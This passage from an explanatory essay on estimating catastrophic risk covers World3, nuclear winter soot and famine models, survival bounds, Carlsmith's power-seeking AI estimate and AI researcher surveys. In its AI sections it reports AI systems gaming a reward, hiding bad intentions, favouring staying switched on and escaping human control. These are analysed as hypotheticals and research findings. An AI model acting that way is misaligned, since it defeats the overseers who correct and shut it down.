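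Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and fitted 35 of the model's parameters to eight sets of data, including population, food and industrial production. Their program varied one parameter at a time, kept whichever value brought the simulation closest to the data, and repeated the process many times. This reduced the average error by 18 per cent compared with the standard run. In the recalibrated model, resource depletion still causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

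That window is now about half over, though Nebel and colleagues said themselves that the date was not the reliable part of their results. Some of the fitted values are also hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force was 102 per cent, and the delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116. The simulation of human welfare fitted the data only half as well as before. Adjusting 35 numbers can improve a model's overall match to the data without making it a more accurate description of how the world works.

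A more basic weakness of the data is that the two quantities that cause the model's collapses, remaining non-renewable resources and persistent pollution, are hard to measure (Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues, 2015). Nebel and colleagues had to use fossil fuel consumption and carbon dioxide as stand-ins. The scenarios also differ most after growth peaks, while nearly all the data come from the years of growth, so a good fit so far is little help in predicting which scenario will follow. On the recalibrated measure, the standard run and the pollution scenario have almost the same error (0.33 and 0.35), though they collapse for different reasons.

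Economists criticized World3 from the start. William Nordhaus complained in 1973 that its builders were measuring without data. Others objected that it left out prices and underrated human ingenuity. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so firms recycle it, mine poorer ore or switch to aluminium. World3 combines all non-renewable resources into one stock, so it cannot represent a switch from one metal to another.

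Defenders reply that the scenarios were never predictions, and that critics tend to attack a single run. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) reports their main argument, that most runs end in collapse under many different assumptions. Defenders also say that extraction technology has not advanced as fast as early critics expected.

The price objection is strong for metals but weaker for pollution, since nobody owns the atmosphere and no price rises automatically as it fills with carbon dioxide. Even where prices work, a new mine or power station can take a decade to build, so the delays remain. But defenders who call the standard run only an illustration cannot also cite its fit with the data as evidence that collapse is near. World3 is useful for explaining how a growing system can overshoot its limits, but there is little reason to trust it about when,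 or whether, ours will. Nebel and colleagues accept that its equations hold only while growth continues, because people in a collapsing economy would reorganise how they live.

### From nuclear war to famine

Nuclear winter is the idea that smoke from burning cities would block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. Researchers study it with a chain of models, each using the results of the one before. Bombs set cities on fire, and the fires send up soot. If the soot reaches the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, it stays there for years and absorbs sunlight. The surface then cools, crops fail and people starve.

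In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers followed this chain for six sizes of war. The smaller ones were between India and Pakistan, and the largest was between the United States, its allies and Russia. Three of the six are enough to show the range:

| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons | Direct deaths | Fall in crop calories | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
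| 5 million tonnes | 100 | 27 million | 7% | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 | 164 million | up to 50% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 360 million | about 90% | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest war, farming regions cool by up to 1.5°C. In the largest, they cool by almost 15°C. By comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C colder than now in the last ice age. The team fed the simulated temperature, rain and sunlight into a model of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans. Even a 7 per cent loss in crop production would be worse than any since global records began in 1961.

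To estimate how many people would starve because of the crop losses, the team had to make assumptions about how people would behave. They assumed that all stored food is gone after the first year, that countries stop trading food, and that people eat half the grain they would normally feed to animals. They also assumed that each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 calories a day and gives the rest nothing.

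The results depend heavily on these assumptions. By the same method, stopping the food trade in 2010 with no war would have left about 5 per cent of people, or some 350 million, without food. That is more than in the smallest war, because in the war scenario people also eat animal feed. If the world shared its food equally, wasted none and gave all the feed grain to people, everyone could survive even with 47 million tonnes of soot, an amount that could otherwise starve 2.5 billion people. The team also left out cold-tolerant crops and emergency foods such as seaweed, which would reduce the toll, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would increase it.

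### The soot problem

All these figures start from a given amount of soot in the stratosphere. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, explains how researchers estimate what a fire produces:

soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned

The National Academies cite fuel loads of 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre for American cities, estimates that 19 to 75 per cent of the fuel burns, and a yield of 7.68 grams of soot per kilogram of building burned. With these figures, a fire covering 10 square kilometres would produce about 200 to 1,200 tonnes of soot. But the best-known studies of an India–Pakistan war estimated fuel from population, at 11 tonnes per person. In a district with 30,000 people per square kilometre, that is 330 kilograms per square metre, and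 a fire of the same size could produce about 19,000 tonnes of soot.

Part of this hundredfold range reflects real differences between targets, since a crowded district has more to burn than a suburb. To produce the soot listed for the smallest war in the table, each weapon would have to generate 50,000 tonnes, which would take bigger, denser or sootier fires than any of these. Sootier fires are possible, because burning oil gives off five to seven times as much soot per kilogram as burning buildings. Many studies also assume that every detonation starts a mass fire, which the National Academies consider unlikely. Nagasaki's fire covered about a quarter of the area of Hiroshima's.

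The soot must then rise above the weather, because rain usually clears smoke from the lower atmosphere within about a week. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018), a study from Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, simulated the fires from the 100-weapon war. The fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the usual 5 million, but most of it never rose above the weather, and no run produced a nuclear winter. When the researchers instead started with 5 million tonnes at high altitude, their climate model cooled about as much as earlier ones had. The two sides therefore mostly agree on how high-altitude soot affects the climate, and their dispute is over how much soot gets that high.

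Wagman and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, combined a model of individual smoke plumes with a global climate model for the same war. Weak fires, with plumes only 2 to 4 kilometres high, had a negligible effect on climate, but the effect grew as fires became more intense. The Australian wildfires of 2019–20 provide a partial test. Using satellite estimates, the National Academies calculate that about 28 per cent of the smoke reached the stratosphere, with a margin of error of 27 percentage points either way. Forest smoke also contains much less black carbon, which heats the smoke and lifts it higher, than some simulations of nuclear war assume.

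The National Academies committee ran no models of its own. It judged the climate physics relatively solid and found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in food systems and human behaviour. The least certain physical quantity is the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere, and all the later effects depend on it. The committee also thought that countries would probably use only about half their weapons. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the 2022 team's largest war.

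The committee wanted different groups to run the same scenarios through their models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) describes a dispute that has divided university and weapons-laboratory scientists since the 1980s, and notes that the committee largely avoided saying which existing studies were more credible. A United Nations panel should report in 2027. Researchers still use the old soot figures. For example, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates extra skin cancer deaths in America, China and Russia based on 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot.

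### How one failure brings down others

The 2022 famine figures are based on the assumption that every country stops trading food. Models of cascading failures can help show when that would happen. Researchers represent countries, power stations or banks as points in a network, connect them by what flows between them, and give each point a rule for when it fails. Then they make one point fail and see what happens to the rest. They are looking for *systemic risk*, the chance that the failure of one part causes the whole system to fail.

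In a simple example, five countries each export 80 units of grain and could export at most 100. A drought wipes out one country's exports. Its customers turn to the other four, and each of these gets orders for 20 more units, which brings it to its limit.

Now suppose each country was already exporting 85 units. After the same drought, the other four face orders for about 106 units each, more than they can supply. Buyers bid up the price, and all four governments ban exports to keep bread cheap at home. The world market loses all 425 units of exports, although the drought destroyed only 85.

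The result depends heavily on the rule for governments. If they ship as much as they can instead of banning exports, importers still get 400 units, a shortfall of 6 per cent. The number of exporters matters too. Ten countries exporting 85 each could cope with losing one, since the other nine would each need to send only about 94. If two fail, the remaining eight each face orders for 106, so they ban exports and the whole market shuts down.

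Power grids work in a similar way, because electricity from a failed line shifts to the lines around it. Engineers know how an overloaded line will behave, since its protective equipment disconnects it at a set level. A government's response to a doubling of bread prices is harder to predict, so a cascade model of a grid deserves more trust than one of the grain trade. The hardest cases involve several networks at once. For example, water pumps and telephone exchanges need electricity, and repair crews need telephones to restore it.

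A nuclear strike on one region could harm others through supply chains, finance and communications, though the same connections could also bring help. The National Academies found that these links are poorly understood. Their committee pointed out that the subjects where policymakers most need answers are also the most uncertain.

### Why AI has no equivalent model

The modellers set all the simulated wars of 2022 to begin in the week of 15 May, and the grain example likewise assumes a drought. Nothing in a climate or crop model bears on whether a war will start. A model can show what would follow from an event and which assumptions change the outcome most, but its users have to get the probability of the event from another source.

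Models still have many other uses. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) praises a 2012 study of Britain's power system that considered only nine possible futures. The study found that short-lived equipment in homes and businesses makes it easier to adapt when the energy supply changes, presumably because people will soon replace it anyway. A reader can check that reasoning without knowing how likely each future is.

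When a model is run thousands of times with random inputs, the percentage of runs that end in collapse depends on the range of inputs the modeller chose. A result of 30 per cent should therefore not be read as a probability of collapse in the real world. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which simulates civilisations that collapse and recover, varied resources and the rate of depletion at random but fixed the rate of outside dangers for each scenario, which it called a "narrative-level judgment". Those dangers include interstellar conflict and AI misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The model therefore includes AI as part of a rate chosen to suit the scenario's story, and does not represent how AI would cause harm.

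A model of an AI catastrophe would need an account of how it would happen, and researchers have not agreed on one. Some expect people to use AI to make a pathogen or attack infrastructure. Others expect AI systems to escape human control, suddenly or over many years. Each route would need its own chain of models. Nuclear modellers know the explosive yield of a warhead, but nobody knows what future AI systems will be able to do. The soot from a nuclear war would also obey known physical laws, and modellers can partly check their calculations against volcanoes and wildfires. A capable AI system might change its behaviour in response to attempts to stop it, and no past disaster shows what would happen then. Human decisions would matter at almost every step, and they are hard to model even for nuclear war.

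Researchers can still model parts of the problem. If an AI system shut down a region's power grid, a cascade model could trace the effects on water, telephones and food much as it would after a storm. But researchers would have to enter how much of the grid had failed, and no equation yet connects an AI system's abilities to that number.

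## Arguments about the probability of events that have never happened

Neither models nor history can supply the probability of human extinction, so some researchers try to estimate it, or at least set a limit on it, by reasoning. They either start from the few facts available, such as how long humans have already survived, or break a hypothetical disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each.

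### What 200,000 years of survival rules out

Humanity has survived every asteroid, eruption and natural plague of at least the past 200,000 years. If natural extinction were likely in any given year, surviving this long would be very improbable. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this reasoning in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to set an upper limit on the yearly probability of extinction from natural causes.

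They assume that the risk is the same every year and call it μ. The chance of surviving one year is then 1 − μ. The chance of surviving t years in a row is 1 − μ multiplied by itself t times, which for small risks is almost exactly

chance of surviving t years = e^(−μt)

where e is about 2.718. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, μt comes to 20 over 200,000 years, and the chance of surviving that long is about 1 in 485 million. So the true risk is almost certainly lower than that.

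Researchers set an upper limit on μ, the yearly probability of natural extinction, by deciding how unlikely a run of luck they are prepared to believe in. If they assume that humanity's 200,000 years of survival had at least a 1 in 10 chance, μ is at most 2.3 divided by 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000. If they accept a chance as low as one in a million, the limit is 13.8 divided by 200,000, or roughly 1 in 14,000. μ is therefore likely to be below 1 in 87,000 and almost certain to be below 1 in 14,000. Over a century, these limits come to about 0.1 and 0.7 per cent. The true risk could be far smaller, and counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the 1 in 87,000 limit to 1 in 870,000.

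The obvious objection is that only species that survive can study their own past, so perhaps any scientists would find a reassuring record, however dangerous their world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that scientists must find some survival behind them, but not 200,000 years of it. If species typically died out within 1,000 years and typically needed a million years to develop science, nearly all would die out first. The few that succeeded would have developed science unusually fast, after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would find a record much shorter than ours. Correcting for survivorship in this model moves the limit from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000 at worst.

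That answer fails if science can't arrive early. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, every species with scientists would have survived at least that long, so its survival record would not be evidence about the risk. The researchers find such a fixed timetable implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe. This is modest support, since making art requires far less knowledge than dating fossils. Other mammals are a better check, because the survival of most of them did not affect whether humans would develop science. Their extinction rates, at most about 1 in 560,000 a year for a typical species, are well within the limit.

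The limit applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and putting 81 into the formula gives a limit of 2.8 per cent a year. A risk that size would make extinction almost certain within two centuries, so humanity's survival since 1945 rules out very little. For a technology that nobody has built yet, t is zero and the record sets no limit on the risk.

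Snyder-Beattie and colleagues still think human-made dangers are probably greater than natural ones, though they admit that this involves far more speculation. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, which is itself a guess, the risk that year was more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the varied environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children.

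### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Physicists can sometimes calculate the risk from a new technology directly. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, which seems small enough to settle the question.

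Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why it shouldn't. A calculation gives the probability of disaster *if the reasoning behind it is sound*. Write X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The two terms are then about one in a billion and exactly one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the report had put the risk at 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be one in a million.

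A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the report is, if anything, too low. Journals retract only about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but by one statistical model's estimate, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, despite having good reason to be careful. Even a paper by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and colleagues contains an error, though it does not affect the conclusions. The paper gives the chance of surviving 200,000 years at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 200 million, but its own formula gives 1 in 485 million.

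An argument can also be wrong because of its model or underlying theory, even if its arithmetic is correct. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They knew the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory itself was incomplete. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet.

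The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give it, and one of their own cases shows how much it matters. The safety case for an earlier American collider put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion a year. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. The physicists had relied partly on the Earth having survived natural cosmic rays, without allowing for the fact that nobody could have observed the opposite. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected limit was one in a trillion, lower than the original, so the flaw had not hidden a higher risk.

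Someone who expects most errors to be of this harmless kind can choose a tiny P(X|not A) and keep the total small, but they can't quote 10⁻⁴⁰ as the risk without defending the value they chose. The best way to shrink that probability is to find a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. If both rest on the same physical theory, an error in the theory could invalidate both.

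The same correction lowers very high estimates but changes mid-range ones much less. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of doom from AI at 99.99 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the reasoning behind this estimate is unsound, and the risk in that case is 5 per cent, the estimate drops to about 90 per cent.

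### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and he thinks humanity has avoided the black ones so far by luck. The Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded two and a half times the 6 megatons that its designers had calculated, and Bostrom asks what would have happened if the scientists had instead made their mistake in the calculation showing that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere.

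His main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nobody knew in advance that a bomb would need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, a government could not have kept the secret for long, and anyone with a grudge could have destroyed a city.

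The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no dependable way to solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so widely that a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means at least as much harm as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom describes four ways it could come about:

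| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer |
| 2b | Very many actors each gain from doing slight damage | Global warming of 15 or 20°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its users overlook | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into "strange matter" |

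The Type 1 scenario depends on population size. If just one person in a million wanted to use a homemade nuclear bomb, a world of eight billion would have 8,000 of them, and a few hundred successful attacks would be enough to devastate civilization.

A record of harmless inventions gives only limited reassurance about future ones. Suppose humanity has made 1,000 important inventions without drawing a black ball. By the reasoning behind the survival limit, the share of black balls is probably below about 1 in 430. But a share just under that would still mean about a 90 per cent chance of drawing one in the next thousand inventions. The calculation also treats all inventions as equally risky, although gene synthesis gives its users far more scope for harm than the plough did.

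The hypothesis does not specify a date or a technology, so no run of harmless inventions could refute it. Bostrom calls it an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That position is sensible, but it gives weak support to the measures he discusses. He argues that a general defence against type 1 inventions would need real-time surveillance of the whole world. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that worldwide surveillance by states is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a defence. Bostrom himself accepts that protective technology can end a period of vulnerability, but the urn metaphor makes this easy to forget because no ball in the urn cancels another.

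### Multiplying the steps to an AI catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, covers only the risk of catastrophe from AI by 2070. Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. He divides the route to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones have happened.

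| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
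| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He had never claimed much precision. Low values for every step gave him about 1 per cent and high values about 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

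Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened, and people find that hard to do. If six steps each look 50 per cent likely and are independent, the chance of all six is 1.6 per cent. But the steps may share a cause. For example, governments and companies might be equally likely to turn out careless, which makes every step 90 per cent likely, or careful, which makes every step 10 per cent likely. Each step, taken alone, is still 50 per cent likely, yet the chance of all six is now about 27 per cent. Using 50 per cent for every step ignores that, once the first few have happened, governments and companies are probably careless and the remaining steps are more likely.

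Disaster can also come by other routes. Carlsmith calls his product a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for those that don't fit his steps. He excludes people's misuse of AI. If there were four independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 18.5 per cent. Correlation has the opposite effect here, lowering the total. If all four disasters were possible only in a world that was careless about risk, they would tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one could be as low as 5 per cent.

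The form of the question also affects the estimate. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, complains that Carlsmith asks how people might avoid catastrophe rather than how they might reach a state of lasting safety, and that this may bias readers towards low numbers. Svarc discusses a paper that replaces the long chain with just two premises, roughly that people will build extremely powerful AI and that such AI will destroy humanity. It treats objections as "survival stories", each describing a way humanity might survive. Someone who gives four such stories a 10 per cent chance each, independently, gets a 66 per cent chance that all four fail. A person who dislikes confident predictions will tend to estimate a low risk using Carlsmith's format and a high risk using this one.

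### Thorstad on whether AI would seek power

The third and fourth steps rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals would all find certain things useful, especially power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful but argues that catastrophe requires much more, because agents would have to want power enough to disempower humanity for it. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system's goals could also be wrong without being dangerous, for example if it slightly overvalued green tea.

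People who worry about AI point to systems that learned the wrong goal in training. One system was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that such examples involve very simple systems, while language models understand a good deal of human morality. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

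That is weak evidence, because a system can describe what people value without sharing those values. Thorstad accepts that a system with bad intentions would have reason to hide them. Carlsmith's example is a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent won't make it try to win, even after it learns what people mean by "good".

Thorstad is more convincing about the mathematical version of the argument, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They proved that, in a simplified world, most ways of assigning values to outcomes favour staying switched on, roughly because being off is a single outcome while staying on leaves many open. For example, an agent might be able to be off or reach either of two other outcomes, and value the three at 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Being off gets the top value in only two of the six possible orders. Thorstad objects that counting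 orders can't establish which values training will produce. He gives the example of an old woman crossing the road. He could commit many crimes against her and help her across in only one way, but his preference for helping isn't a matter of luck.

Thorstad's objection does not rule out Carlsmith's fourth step. It targets the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, whereas the fourth step needs only some of the systems in use to seek power. If companies run millions of systems, a rare failure could be enough for that step, though perhaps not for the fifth.

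Thorstad also questions how much reducing the risk would achieve if it were high. At a constant 20 per cent risk of extinction per century, humanity could expect to survive only four more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk would add just one. *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* outlines one of his papers, which argues that leading models leave out this cumulative risk and so overstate, by many orders of magnitude, the value of reducing risk. Defenders reply that the risk may soon fall. In a forum comment, Mathers gives at least a 25 per cent chance that it drops below 1 in 100,000 a century once people have settled dozens of star systems. At that rate, removing a 20 per cent risk now would gain some 20,000 centuries. These enormous values depend on guesses about the distant future and have no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is this century.

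### What the arguments can settle

None of these arguments compels people with very different estimates to agree. Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave overall estimates ranging from 0.00002 per cent (Thorstad) to more than 77 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the risk at between 10 and 20 per cent but, Axios reports, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

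Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, thinks that people who disagree about the probability of an AI disaster can still decide a good deal. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. One objection, known as *Pascal's mugging*, is that if tiny probabilities of vast harm count, anyone can block anything by inventing a terrible enough outcome. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are nowhere near tiny. But those claims rest partly on the arguments that Thorstad disputes, and Thorstad thinks a claim this strong needs a correspondingly strong argument.

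Even so, Thorstad's own figure comes to one in five million, which is twice Price's limit. It is also the kind of number that Ord and colleagues warn about. Unless he had already allowed for being wrong, a 1 per cent chance that Carlsmith's original 5 per cent is right would raise it to 1 in 2,000. So the arguments make it hard to defend either ignoring the risk or treating doom as nearly certain. They don't show how much anyone should give up to reduce the risk, because a risk of 1 in 2,000 and a risk of 1 in 5 might call for quite different policies.

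Carlsmith's breakdown helps locate disagreements. He and Thorstad gave similar probabilities that people could build such systems by 2070, at 65 and 75 per cent. Carlsmith gave a 40 per cent probability that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive, while Thorstad gave 0.1 per cent. Further reasoning about agents in general is unlikely to close a gap that large, but evidence about how trained systems behave might.

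## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

People need numbers as well as arguments to compare dangers, and the simplest way to get them is to ask one well-informed person. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. His estimates were 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and about 1 in 10,000 for all natural dangers together. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, so the risk from AI could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 per cent.

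Ord explains his reasons at length, but no calculation shows why they lead to an estimate of 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 50. One author's estimate also doesn't show whether other experts would agree. Researchers therefore use *expert elicitation*, which means asking specialists for numerical judgments by a set procedure, and then combine the answers.

### Median and mean

Suppose nine specialists put the probability of some catastrophe at 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 70 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 per cent. The mean is 15.9 per cent, and the two highest answers account for more than three-quarters of it.

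The mean is so much higher than the median because answers cannot go below zero, which limits how far a low answer can pull the mean down. If the specialist who said 0.1 per cent had said one in a billion, the mean would be about a hundredth of a percentage point lower, but if the one who said 70 per cent had said 99, it would be more than three points higher. Neither change would affect the median.

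Which average to use depends on why people disagree. Someone who thinks one of the nine is right but has no idea which should use the mean. Someone who thinks the highest answers came from people who misread the question would do better with the median. A third option is the geometric mean, which very small answers can affect as much as large ones. For two answers of 10 per cent and 0.001 per cent, the ordinary mean is about 5 per cent and the geometric mean is 0.1 per cent. But a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are.

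### The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of researchers who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The team contacted everyone they could reach, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered, making it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. They asked each person one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random, and asked nearly everyone a fourth, broader question.

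| What the researchers judged | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Once machines outperform people at every task, the long-run result is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

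The answers to the first question are heavily skewed, much like those of the nine imaginary specialists. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 per cent of the answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

The medians in the first two rows are inconsistent. Extinction through losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined, yet its median is twice as high. Perhaps naming a particular route made the disaster easier to imagine. But medians of 5 and 10 per cent can also come from nearly the same set of opinions, because people answer in round numbers. The median jumps from 5 to 10 per cent once half of them say 10 or more, and 47 per cent did so on the general question, compared with 51 per cent on the one about losing control.

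Wording had a much bigger effect on questions about timing. The researchers collectively gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The answers also depended on whether researchers were asked for a year or a probability. Those asked for the year by which there would be even odds of machines mastering every task gave a combined answer of 17 years away, while the probabilities others gave for fixed years implied 34 years.

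Estimates of extinction risk have changed less over time than estimates of timing. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but the medians on the first two extinction questions stayed at 5 and 10 per cent, which is a little odd. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that she had run another edition in 2024 and that its results were coming soon. Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026.

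### Who answered, and what they meant by 5 per cent

Only 15 per cent of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted took part. If worried people were more likely to answer, the results would be too high. A small study of a very different audience shows how strong this kind of selection can be. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put an adapted version of the first question to people attending a talk at Harvard on Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 people was in the 40 to 60 per cent band, about ten times the researchers' figure. These people had chosen to attend a talk on the book, and the question also told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

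Grace's team tried to avoid this. They offered participants $50 and described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. About 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because of the extinction questions. The most convincing check is the median among researchers who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These researchers had no strong reason to seek the survey out, and their median was also 5 per cent.

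The 5 per cent figure is harder to interpret because the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. AI Impacts concedes that many respondents may have had disempowerment in mind rather than literal extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines in January 2024 nonetheless announced that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

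People may also answer 5 per cent when they only mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which the median American also gave 5 per cent, for extinction this century from any cause. In a separate experiment, college graduates first saw the odds of some rare events, such as 1 in 300,000 for death by lightning, then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who had answered in the usual way.

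Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed. She argues that a researcher who means one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that those who have thought most about the subject give somewhat higher answers. The first argument is good, but the second is weaker because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to keep thinking about it. Repeating the lightning experiment with AI researchers would settle much of this disagreement.

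The people surveyed know how to build AI systems, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting. A 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

### The persuasion tournament

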